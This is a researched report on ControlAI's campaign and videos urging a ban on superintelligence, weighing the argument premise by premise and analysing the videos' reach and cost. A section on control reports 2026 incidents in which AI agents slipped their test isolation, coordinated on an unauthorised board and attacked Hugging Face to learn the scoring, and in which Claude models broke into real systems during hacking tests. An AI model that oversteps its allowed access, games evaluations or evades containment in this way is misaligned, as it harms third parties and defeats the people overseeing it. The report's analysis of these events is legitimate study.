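# ControlAI's video campaign for a ban on superintelligence

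## ControlAI and the videos it makes and sponsors

ControlAI is a non-profit advocacy group based in London. It wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at virtually all intellectual work, because it believes such a system could kill every human. The group briefs lawmakers, talks to journalists, buys advertising and makes videos. It also helps independent YouTube creators make videos about the danger, and pays some of them. Viewers can write to their elected representatives through a ControlAI website.

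Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. Miotti came from Conjecture, a London AI company whose co-founder, Connor Leahy, is now ControlAI's US director. ControlAI's official biography, *Andrea Miotti*, lists commentary for TIME, The Guardian, Nature and the BBC, and presents Miotti as able to explain AI to general audiences. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) repeats the group's message, urging governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

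### Three early campaigns, then a single subject

ControlAI started in October 2023, ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It first campaigned against "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. In *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, ControlAI argues that these policies would in practice have let companies build ever more powerful models without limits, and takes credit for keeping them out of the summit's communiqué.

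In November and December 2023, ControlAI fought a proposal to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products, from the EU's AI Act. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* gives as one reason that small firms would have carried all the liability for harms from models they had not made. ControlAI counts the result as a win. But governments, AI companies and other campaigners were also trying to influence the same texts, and a list of achievements cannot show how much of the outcome was due to ControlAI.

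The third campaign was about deepfakes, which are fabricated images, audio or video of real people. It ran from December 2023 to June 2024, according to the copy of ControlAI's campaign list in Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI Past Campaigns*. It looked little like the present campaign. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* describes draft bills for the UK and the US and a coalition made up mostly of organisations from outside the field of AI risk.

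Since the end of 2024 ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain why in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). They argue that officials will be under pressure to settle for half-measures, because a country that adopts a ban gives up economic and military advantages. They think only a clear belief that human survival depends on the ban is strong enough to resist that pressure, and that a general dislike of AI is too weak and can even do harm. They still call the deepfakes work sincere, but ControlAI now counts staff time spent on job losses, "AI ethics" or autonomous weapons as a failure.

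The same reasoning explains why a group that lobbies politicians spends money on videos. Miotti and colleagues think that the officials who negotiate treaties are mostly guided by what their colleagues and relatives talk about, what is in the news, and what legislators and voters ask for. They expect governments to ignore a ban that only one small faction wants, so they think pressure has to come from many places at once. The videos are meant to get the public to add to that pressure. ControlAI compares its method to a sales funnel. It picks steps that it can count, such as a lawmaker briefed or a message sent, and tells staff to increase the number.

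### Size, legal form and money

Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) reports a team of fewer than 15 people, with one each in Canada and Germany. In the UK, ControlAI is a private company limited by guarantee, according to its *About Us* page. This form has no shareholders, and many non-profits use it. ControlAI is not a registered charity. In the US it is a 501(c)(4), the tax category for "social welfare" groups, which may lobby freely. Donors get no tax deduction, and US law does not generally require the groups to publish their donors' names.

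ControlAI discloses little about who pays for its work. Its *About Us* page lists nine staff members but no funders. In its fundraising post, ControlAI invites individuals considering a gift of $100,000 or more to get in touch and says it isn't set up to take smaller donations, so it presumably depends on a few large givers.

German lobbying rules have made the name of one ControlAI donor public. The lobby register of the Bundestag (2026), Germany's parliament, has an entry for ControlAI at a Washington address. It shows donations of between €110,001 and €120,000 for February to December 2025. One donor, Secure Future Research, gave an amount in that same range, with no conditions on how ControlAI spends it. The entry does not show who is behind Secure Future Research. That sum could not have covered a team of about a dozen, plus adverts and sponsorships, for most of a year, so most of the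 money must come some other way, probably through the British company. The register does not list the sources of that money.

Miotti and colleagues want ControlAI to be much larger and ask for about $50 million a year, including $16 million for advertising space. They estimate that this budget would give them about a 10% chance of winning an international ban, but say the estimate is mostly gut feeling.

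### Two definitions of superintelligence

ControlAI's campaign site defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". An animated film that ControlAI made with the YouTube channel Rational Animations in 2025 uses a different idea. It follows AI progress up to systems that *RA x ControlAI video* (2025), the post that published the script, describes as "vastly smarter than all of humanity combined".

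The campaign site's wording is about power, while the film's is about intelligence. They also set different thresholds, since a system could outmatch any single country and still be weaker than all of humanity acting together. ControlAI has used both, and its Direct Institutional Plan of March 2025 refers to systems "more intelligent than all of humanity combined".

The choice of definition affects how much the campaign still has to prove. If superintelligence is defined by intelligence, the campaign must also show that a very clever system would gain power over the physical world and that people could not stop it. A visitor who accepts the site's definition by power has already accepted most of this, because no nation acting alone could count on being able to switch off a machine stronger than any nation.

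Other definitions of superintelligence are also in use. *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, a video by the science channel MinuteEarth, directs viewers to ControlAI's campaign. Its description uses the older academic definition, which covers any mind that far outperforms people at thinking in nearly every field that matters. A UK parliamentarian who supports ControlAI has proposed another definition in an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It describes superintelligent systems by the damage they could do, such as escaping human oversight. A ban would need a test that an inspector could apply to a system before it was finished, and none of these definitions includes one.

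### Its own videos, adverts and creators' videos

ControlAI publishes some videos under its own name. Its home page has a short introduction to superintelligence, and ControlAI (2025) launched a podcast hosted by Max Winga, a member of its staff. Its first three episodes were long conversations, one with Miotti and Leahy, one with the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, and one with a YouTuber called Dr Waku. The episode with Adler lasts more than an hour and a half, and material like this suits people who are already interested.

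ControlAI pays platforms to show its adverts, and it plans for people to see them repeatedly. Miotti and colleagues expect that an average person must see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it, which is a common rule of thumb in marketing. They assume an average price on YouTube of roughly $9 per thousand showings, and want to test versions of each advert against one another in cycles of about two weeks. Above all, they want viewers to email or phone a lawmaker.

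Creator collaborations work differently, because the audience has chosen the channel and already trusts the presenter. Miotti explained the approach to reporters by saying that much of the public now gets its information from creators, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) relates. The group counts 14 such videos between December 2024 and January 2026. Miotti and colleagues describe their creator collaborations as a mix of paid and free, without saying which were which. These are the main ones, with one further video that carries the campaign's link:

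- Spring 2025: "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?", by Rational Animations. Longterm Wiki dates the script post to 2 May 2025.
- October 2025: an episode of SciShow, the popular science channel of the author and YouTuber Hank Green. ControlAI paid to sponsor it.
- By April 2026: "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the title as an example of ControlAI's work with creators but does not name the maker, who remains unidentified here.
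- 2025 or later: MinuteEarth's "Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All". Its description opens with a link to the campaign site, though it does not mention a payment.

ControlAI's influence on the videos varies considerably. It was close to being a co-author of the Rational Animations video. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, adapted the script with Miotti from a longer text, *The Compendium*, and ControlAI gave several rounds of comments. MinuteEarth credits its script to its own David Goldenberg and lists eight references, most of them academic papers.

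The Rational Animations film ends by asking viewers to support or join ControlAI. On LessWrong, a forum where many people in AI safety discuss their work, a commenter on *RA x ControlAI video* called the film great but wished it had ended with general advice on what people can do about AI risk. The commenter thought that tying it to a single organisation would make it age worse and might betray viewers' trust. Someone replied, agreeing about the ageing but asking whether the worry was about ControlAI in particular or would apply to any group. The objection holds either way, because a viewer who came for an explanation of AI leaves with a recommendation for the organisation that helped write the film.

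### The campaign site

ControlAI released its main campaign video on 12 September 2025, with a link to campaign.controlai.com. No transcript of the video has turned up, but the site sets out the campaign's case in writing. In January 2026, the site was a single page that took a few minutes to read.

The page opens with a headline saying that top AI experts say AI poses "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The next line gives the remedy, prohibiting the development of superintelligence, and a button marked "Take Action" follows, all before any explanation.

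The page next quotes the *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023, and names six of its signatories. It introduces Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever as the three most-cited AI researchers in the world, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as heads of the leading AI companies. The company heads are a shrewd choice, since people rarely warn the public against their own product. All six appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of signatories.

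A video appears below the portraits, followed by a short passage headed "What can we do?" It says that the risk comes from superintelligent AI, which would be more powerful than any nation; that such AI could arrive before 2030; and that countries must therefore coordinate so that nobody builds it anywhere. The passage does not explain why a superintelligent system would be hostile or hard to control, or how it might kill people. By August 2026 the group's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, had one more sentence on this: "No method exists to contain or control such a system." Up to this point, the campaign site relies on visitors' trust in the experts and leaves it to the videos to explain how the harm would happen.

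Endorsements from six other people follow: Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former UK defence secretary; Steven Adler, the podcast guest, who led tests for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI; the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Stuart Russell; the historian Yuval Noah Harari; and Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, another group that campaigns on AI risk. Adler and Yampolskiy explicitly mention human extinction, and Yampolskiy wants "hard limits, now" on AI that improves itself.

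The others are more measured. Russell asks for "effective regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level", and Aguirre says that superintelligence, if anyone builds it, should first be safe, controllable and wanted by the public. Both positions allow for building it one day under strict conditions. The first six of the twelve people on the page are there because they signed a sentence about risk, and several of the endorsers ask for something milder than a ban, but a hurried visitor could easily think that all twelve had called for one.

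The page ends with an invitation to join the people who have already taken action. The button opens a tool that helps visitors contact their lawmakers.

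## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

The fullest version of the campaign's reasoning is in the Rational Animations film, "What if AI just keeps getting smarter?" Its narrator draws a line of AI ability over time, from a 2019 model that could answer short factual questions to the systems of 2025 that pass PhD-level exams, and asks where the line goes next. The film, the site and Miotti's recent essays together make an argument with five premises:

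1. Leading experts warn that AI could cause human extinction.
2. AI that improves AI will lead to superintelligence, perhaps before 2030.
3. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.
4. An uncontrolled superintelligence could wipe people out through indifference, without any ill will.
5. A worldwide prohibition can prevent this.

Nearly all of the film is about self-improvement, control and indifference. The only response the narrator suggests is that humanity could stop, or at least slow down, until it knows how to stay in charge. The demand for a worldwide ban comes from the site and Miotti's essays.

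### What the experts signed

The signatories of the 2023 statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The best-known signatories are the six on ControlAI's site: Hinton, Bengio, Sutskever, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

ControlAI's headline, that AI poses a risk "on par with nuclear war", goes further than the signatories' statement. A government can put two dangers on the same list of priorities without thinking them equally likely or deadly. The signatories gave no probability or date and did not ask for a ban. Somebody who wanted only safety research and some regulation could have signed in good conscience. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, points out that Altman still describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company".

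A later document fits the campaign better, though it still leaves a way to lift the ban. In 2025, Hinton, Bengio and more than 800 other prominent figures signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, according to a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Miotti adds that the supporters included Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

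The film's narrator claims that the founders of every top AI company have spoken out about extinction. A commenter on the published script knew of no such statement from Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese company DeepSeek. The film-makers conceded the point and said they had written the line before DeepSeek became a leading lab.

Other experts reject the warning altogether. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has argued for years that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that engineers can build limits into AI systems. The usual evidence on the field as a whole is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. *An Open Letter*, an online appeal about the dangers of AI, reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The rest put the chance lower. The appeal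 rounds this up to about half of all AI scientists, which matches only the top of the range. The survey is also three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

So a large minority of the field takes extinction seriously. That is reason enough for a government to look into it, but it is far from a consensus, and even further from a consensus for a ban. Miotti and colleagues nevertheless write that experts can truly agree on only one way to avoid extinction: not building superintelligence. They say the public record is thin because many researchers at AI companies worry in private but keep quiet in public. They may be right, but nobody can count how many researchers do this.

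### AI that builds better AI

In the film's account of self-improvement, an AI that can do anything a person can do on a computer can also do AI research, so each generation helps build a better one and progress accelerates. The narrator adds that a company can run millions of copies of a finished model, and that an improvement one copy finds can be shared with all the others.

To show that machines can get that far, the narrator appeals to principles of computation, which supposedly suggest that a large enough model could do any intellectual task a human can. The universal approximation theorem appears on screen at this point. Under this theorem, a neural network (the kind of program behind modern AI) with enough units can match any continuous function as closely as one likes.

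Commenters explained why the theorem does not support the claim. Polynomials have the same property, as does a huge lookup table that stores an answer for every input, but that is no reason to expect either to be able to run a company. The network may also need to be absurdly large, because the number of units the theorem calls for can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Finally, the theorem does not cover learning. A network that could represent the right function may never learn it from a limited set of examples, or may fail on cases outside that set.

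One commenter first called the use of the theorem dishonest, then withdrew the word. A member of the Rational Animations team later accepted that the criticism was broadly correct and called the error an honest mistake, although the main scriptwriter still disagreed when last asked. The premise does not depend on the theorem. The film also argues that people have repeatedly predicted a limit to AI progress and been wrong. This argument is not proof either, but it has held up well since the film was made.

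The narrator admits to not knowing when superintelligence will arrive. The "before 2030" date comes from the campaign site, and evidence from the autumn of 2026 has made it easier to defend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

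The figures in its November sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), are uneven. Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finished 46% of the research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities. Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code.

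Faster coding does not necessarily make research equally fast, because the rest of the work can slow the whole process. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined this limit. If half of a team's time goes on work other than coding, and AI cannot speed up that half, even instant, free code would at most double the team's output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling.

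METR has produced the most striking evidence of acceleration. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with some 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, explains that the estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks and dropping to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it relied on.

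*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) turns METR's estimate into a forecast. All six authors, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the speed-up they now infer from METR's report had less than a 4% chance under even the most bullish author's model.

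The forecast moved this far in three months, so it could move back. It also relies on METR's report more than on any other source, so the two are not independent evidence. But ControlAI claims only that superintelligence "could" arrive before 2030, which is hard to call alarmist at the end of 2026.

### Control, and the break-ins of 2026

The film argues that companies have learned to make AI more capable much faster than they have learned to make it do what people want. Chatbots usually refuse to explain how to make a bomb, but users can get round the refusals. So far people have only had to control systems weaker than themselves, whose lies they can catch. Miotti adds that engineers grow an AI system out of data instead of writing it line by line, and cites Amodei's estimate that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside one.

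None of this proves that control is impossible. Researchers may still find a method, and OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help. Lifland and colleagues are sceptical because they think the companies are not on track to make such a researcher trustworthy. They think an untrustworthy one building its own successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Miotti also replies that a solution found by one company would not stop a careless rival from going ahead without it. This is a good argument for government intervention, but a law requiring every company to use the solution would address the problem as well as a ban would.

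The dispute gained a concrete case in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a very hard hacking test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents found one another on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that created the board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a fresh agent with more resources.

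Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The fourth case happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

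Critics of the campaign can fairly say that these were hacking tests, that Anthropic ran them without its usual cyber safeguards, and that Claude had been given reason to think its targets were imaginary. Wanting to score well on a test is also very different from wanting to take over. Anthropic could have prevented its four cases by checking a network connection.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to blame on a faulty setting. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. The agents seriously damaged someone else's interests while pursuing a trivial goal, and the film warns about the same pattern on a far larger scale. The companies do not fully control the agents they already run, though whether anyone could control a superintelligence remains an open question.

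### Extinction through indifference

The film presents the danger from AI as indifference to people rather than hatred of them. Its narrator compares humanity's prospects with those of species that humans wiped out, supposedly because people were busy reshaping the world and did not think the animals worth the effort of saving. Later the narrator compares people to ants on a building site.

A commenter objected that the pictures on screen don't fit the argument about indifference. They show the American buffalo and the passenger pigeon, which people deliberately hunted in enormous numbers. The buffalo also survived, partly because some people decided to protect it. Species that died out when farmers cleared their forests would have illustrated indifference much better. The ants are a poor example too, since builders destroy anthills every day without putting ants in danger of extinction.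 For indifference to wipe out a species, the reshaping of the environment must reach everywhere the species can live.

The film supplies that missing piece by depicting machines that could remake the planet. A defender of the film in the same discussion described an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors, killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. If a superintelligence had that much power and gave human life no weight, it is hard to see how people would survive.

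The objector and the defender disagree mainly about whether a superintelligence would give human life no weight. The objector thought that intelligent beings tend to become more considerate, and that a system trained on human writing would absorb human concerns. On this view, the more likely danger is a person deliberately using a powerful AI to commit murder. The defender answered with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, and mentioned that the mathematician John von Neumann had urged a preventive nuclear strike on the Soviet Union.

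The thesis shows only that an intelligent and uncaring machine is possible, while the film calls extinction the default path. To argue that such a machine is likely, ControlAI has to rely on the claim that nobody knows how to give an AI the right goals. If training turns out to instil even a modest and lasting concern for people, the comparison with extinct species fails.

### What would the law forbid?

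The lack of a test for superintelligence is a practical problem for anyone drafting a law. In *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*, a February 2026 episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Miotti argues for banning AI that can outsmart and overpower humans, but an inspector who waited for proof that a system could do this would act too late.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligence and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, meaning traits that could lead to it. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and the "corporate death penalty" for companies.

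*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues from the sponsors' own words that the bill would criminalize developing, owning or funding AI that is already in use. The first trait on the bill's list is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI" and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. The penalties would cover recklessness as well as intent.

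Supporters could accept this and say that they intend it. The bill would pause advanced AI development anyway, and if self-improvement leads to superintelligence, the law has to block it early. But that is a much bigger request than the one on ControlAI's site, where a visitor could easily think that a ban would affect only some future machine. Miotti and colleagues are franker with donors, writing that a ban would mean, at a minimum, significantly slowing the improvement of general-purpose AI.

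Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone. The existing bill uses that term once without defining it. A definition would be difficult because, by OpenAI's figures, its agents already do a good part of the work under human direction, and there is no obvious line between a very useful assistant and a machine that builds its own successor.

### Inspectors and holdouts

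Miotti's plan for enforcement starts with hardware. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the chips that advanced AI needs. It uses machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and most of the chip designs come from Nvidia in the US. The data centres use as much power as small cities and are visible in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists has used free images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

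This would help inspectors find the buildings, but they would also need access to what goes on inside to know whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Miotti expects the method to become less effective, because better algorithms and smaller chips could, within a few years, bring superintelligence within reach of groups too small to monitor. Miotti offers this as a reason to act quickly. It also means that a treaty based on counting chips would not last unless its members restricted research on algorithms and chips too, and such research is much harder to detect by satellite than a data centre is.

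A treaty would also have to deal with countries that refuse to join. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* argues that money, military interests and geopolitics have made the race impossible to stop, and notes that more than 30,000 people signed an earlier call for a pause without any result. Miotti wants treaty members to deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. Those threats would have some force, since friendly countries control the chip supply. Miotti's main answer, though, is that no country has an interest in anyone building a machine that could overpower every government, including its own. That holds only for leaders who believe a superintelligence would escape control. A leader who expects to control it will want it, and will suspect rivals of wanting it too.

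Miotti's historical comparisons support a ban less than they seem to. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, points to the ozone layer, which began to recover after countries agreed to give up the chemicals that were damaging it, but manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals. The other comparison is with nuclear weapons, which nobody has used in war since 1945. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world could survive those failures, but it could not survive even one failure of a ban on superintelligence if ControlAI is right about the danger.

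Governments are not close to agreeing on a ban. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that the government of the UK, ControlAI's home country, does not think a ban is the right approach. Miotti and colleagues put their chance of success at about 30% even with $500 million a year, ten times the budget they are asking for.

Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, worries about what would happen if a ban succeeded. According to the Marketing AI Institute's summary of his objection to the 2025 call, nobody can prove that superintelligence is safe without building it, so a ban that ends once it is safe would need an official place to build it, and that would put enormous power in the hands of governments that already have armies and police. The objection applies to people such as Aguirre, who leave open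 the possibility of safe superintelligence, but not to a permanent ban.

Some people who fear the same future as ControlAI want a slowdown instead of a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that they would like the development of superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of one year, so that society has time to prepare. Governments would not have to ban the technology permanently, but they would still need to inspect one another's data centres and persuade the leading countries to hold back.

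## How many people the videos reach, and the dispute over paying creators

ControlAI makes and sponsors videos to create public pressure for a ban. It is hard to tell how much pressure the videos create, because the published figures count different things. An impression is one showing of an advert or post on a screen, whether or not anybody watches it. A view means somebody played a video, perhaps for only a few seconds, and minutes watched show how long people stayed. Subscriber numbers measure only a channel's potential audience. Finding out whether the videos changed anybody's mind takes a survey or an experiment.

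The subscriber total in the table below comes from ControlAI (2026), the impressions come from Miotti and colleagues, and the view counts come from The Philadelphia Inquirer, which published them in April 2026.

| Measure | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | over 20 million | the channels behind 14 creator collaborations, December 2024 to January 2026 |
| Impressions | about 200 million | ControlAI's reach to date, paid and unpaid |
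| Views | just over 8,000 | all videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 |
| Views | 1.6 million | one paid collaboration in 2025 |
| Views | 1.8 million | the SciShow episode that ControlAI sponsored |

Each of the two collaborations drew at least 200 times as many views as all the videos on ControlAI's own channel combined, which is why the group seeks out creators. The subscriber total is much less informative, partly because it counts people who follow several science channels more than once. It also includes many people who didn't watch. SciShow alone has over 8 million subscribers, and even if every view of its episode came from a different subscriber, more than three-quarters of them did not watch it.

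The newspaper does not name the video with 1.6 million views. It may be the Rational Animations film, which had 1.4 million views according to *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, a forum post by someone who makes such videos.

Other films about AI risk have done better. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also makes documentaries, has had over 10 million views for "We're Not Ready for Superintelligence" and 3 million for another film. SciShow is a famous channel, but its episode "AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous," produced with the Future of Life Institute, has a listed view count of about 195,000.

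### What $16 million of advertising would buy

Miotti and colleagues assume an average YouTube price of $9 per thousand impressions, within a range of about $3 to $23. The $16 million they want for advertising space would buy about 5.3 billion impressions at the lowest price, 1.8 billion at the average and 0.7 billion at the highest.

They calculate that 800 million impressions would show every American adult an advert about three times, short of their own minimum of seven to ten. They suggest concentrating on a tenth of adults, who would each see about 30 adverts, or a twentieth, who would each see about 60. The 200 million impressions so far come to less than one per American adult, even if all of them were in the United States.

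None of this measures persuasion. An advert counts as an impression even when the viewer is looking at something else, and people can remember a slogan without believing it. Marketers mostly use the seven-to-ten rule to sell products. Miotti and colleagues expect people to keep responding after dozens of showings because the message is new and complicated, but they concede that no academic research supports this. People might just as easily get tired of the message.

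### The price of a minute watched

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen have tried to work out what such videos are worth to a donor. Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that has itself paid for AI safety videos. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposes this formula:

**Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

Qa is the quality of the audience, which equals 1 for a random sample of humanity and rises if viewers have more influence or money. Qf, the fidelity of the message, covers how important the message is and how well the video conveys it, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early AI safety YouTuber. Qm measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the donor wants people to hear. Dividing the result by the cost in dollars gives a cost-effectiveness score.

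Abramovitch assumes that people watch a third of a video when the creator has not supplied data, so a ten-minute video with 1.6 million views would count for about 5.3 million minutes before the quality factors. A donor who thought a ban was half as good a message as some other would halve the score, and one who opposed a ban would make it negative. Miotti and colleagues give no price for any of their sponsorships, so outsiders cannot complete the calculation for ControlAI.

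Abramovitch found that good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, while promoting an existing video through YouTube adverts buys about eight ordinary minutes per dollar. The two figures are in different units, and part of the gap comes from the quality scores that Abramovitch chose, so the comparison is weaker evidence for creators over advertising than it appears. Adverts also have a practical advantage for ControlAI, which can buy more whenever it has the money, while the number of popular creators willing to cover extinction is limited.

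Abramovitch first estimated Rational Animations' total spending from published grants. The channel then supplied a higher figure, $4,395,132, which covers all its work, not only the film with ControlAI. Another creator in the ranking pointed out that Rational Animations ranked eighth for value despite having the most views. Part of the reason was its audience score of 4, against 12 for Miles, a gap the creator thought too wide. Because the factors multiply, a score of 12 would have tripled Rational Animations' result.

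The same creator found mistakes in the data. Correcting the viewing time and cost raised the score for the creator's own short clips from 18 to 389. People seemed to watch closer to 12% of a podcast than 33%, and some podcasters had bought adverts to raise their view counts. An error of that size could easily reorder the ranking, so the ranking is a weak guide to which channel to fund. Cost per view is a cruder measure but needs fewer assumptions. The 80,000 Hours film with 10 million views cost about $126,000, including staff time, or a little over one cent per view.

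### From watching to acting

Abramovitch's formula gives the hundredth minute someone watches the same value as the first. Michael Dickens, a commenter, thought the first minute matters far more. Abramovitch replied that very short videos rarely lead anyone to act and that longer ones are more likely to.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* uses this exchange to argue for counting the actions viewers take instead of the minutes they watch. Its main example is "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", which the small channel Siliconversations released on 30 May 2025. The whole video urged viewers to email their representatives with ControlAI's tool. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. The Rational Animations film had about 18 times as many views but, from what people at ControlAI and Rational Animations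 said, seems to have led to far fewer emails.

The comparison shows that a large audience is not necessarily an active one, though it is rougher than it looks. One viewer can email several representatives, so fewer than one viewer in 40 may have acted. People who follow a small channel about AI may also have been more willing to write than the general audience of an animation channel. Counting emails misses the effect of a film on someone who first learns about the subject from it and acts years later, a limit that the post's author accepts.

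### Whether anyone changes their mind

Miotti and colleagues cite no experiment on whether the videos change opinions. The team behind 80,000 Hours' films has also admitted that it does not know how much impact it is having. Researchers could test this fairly simply by showing a film to a random half of a group and an unrelated video to the rest, then asking everyone the same questions some weeks later. ControlAI's plan to test adverts against one another could show which version gets more clicks, but some of those clicks may come from people who already agreed.

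The closest evidence is about the public as a whole. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk (broadly, extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) last among their worries about AI. Job losses and the effect on human relationships ranked higher, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

ControlAI could take this ranking as proof of the "awareness gap" that Miotti describes, but it is consistent with two explanations. People may not have heard the warning, in which case more videos would help, or they may have heard it and found it remote or unconvincing, in which case repeating it would do little. The ranking is also not evidence that the videos failed, since a campaign that has reached a small part of the public would hardly move a national poll.

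### The SciShow episode

Hank Green's "We've Lost Control of AI", from October 2025, is the most-watched of ControlAI's known collaborations and also the most disputed. In it, Green cites the 2023 statement, compares AI with atomic power, describes a safety test of Anthropic's Claude and ends by recommending ControlAI.

The sponsorship was public. ControlAI announced on 31 October that it had partnered with SciShow on the video, and corbin, a commenter who looked into the backers of such videos, found ControlAI credited in one of Green's. *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (fromjason.xyz, 2025) objects that "The video itself is the advertisement," whereas an ordinary sponsor buys a slot in a video that the channel wanted to make anyway. This distinction is fair, and "partnership" is a vague word for the arrangement because it leaves viewers to guess who proposed the subject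 and who had a say over the script.

The same critic says that Green reads out the 2023 statement almost word for word but leaves out "extinction", and that the video's description omits the word too. If so, ControlAI paid for a video that is unclear about the one risk it wants people to understand.

Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, responded with the video "SciShow Is Lying to You about AI". ControlAI had earlier proposed a collaboration with Brown, who did a little research on the group and disliked the findings. Brown provided sources for the main charges with a follow-up, *Your Favorite Science YouTubers Are Wrong About AI*.

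Brown calls the comparison with atomic power the "biggest lie." Scientists announced the discovery of nuclear fission in January 1939, and the US dropped atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, less than seven years later. The first neural networks date from the 1940s, so by this measure AI has developed far more slowly. Brown's dates are correct, but the result depends on the starting point, and AI's pace is much more impressive when measured from the language models of 2019. The comparison is debatable, but that doesn't make it a lie.

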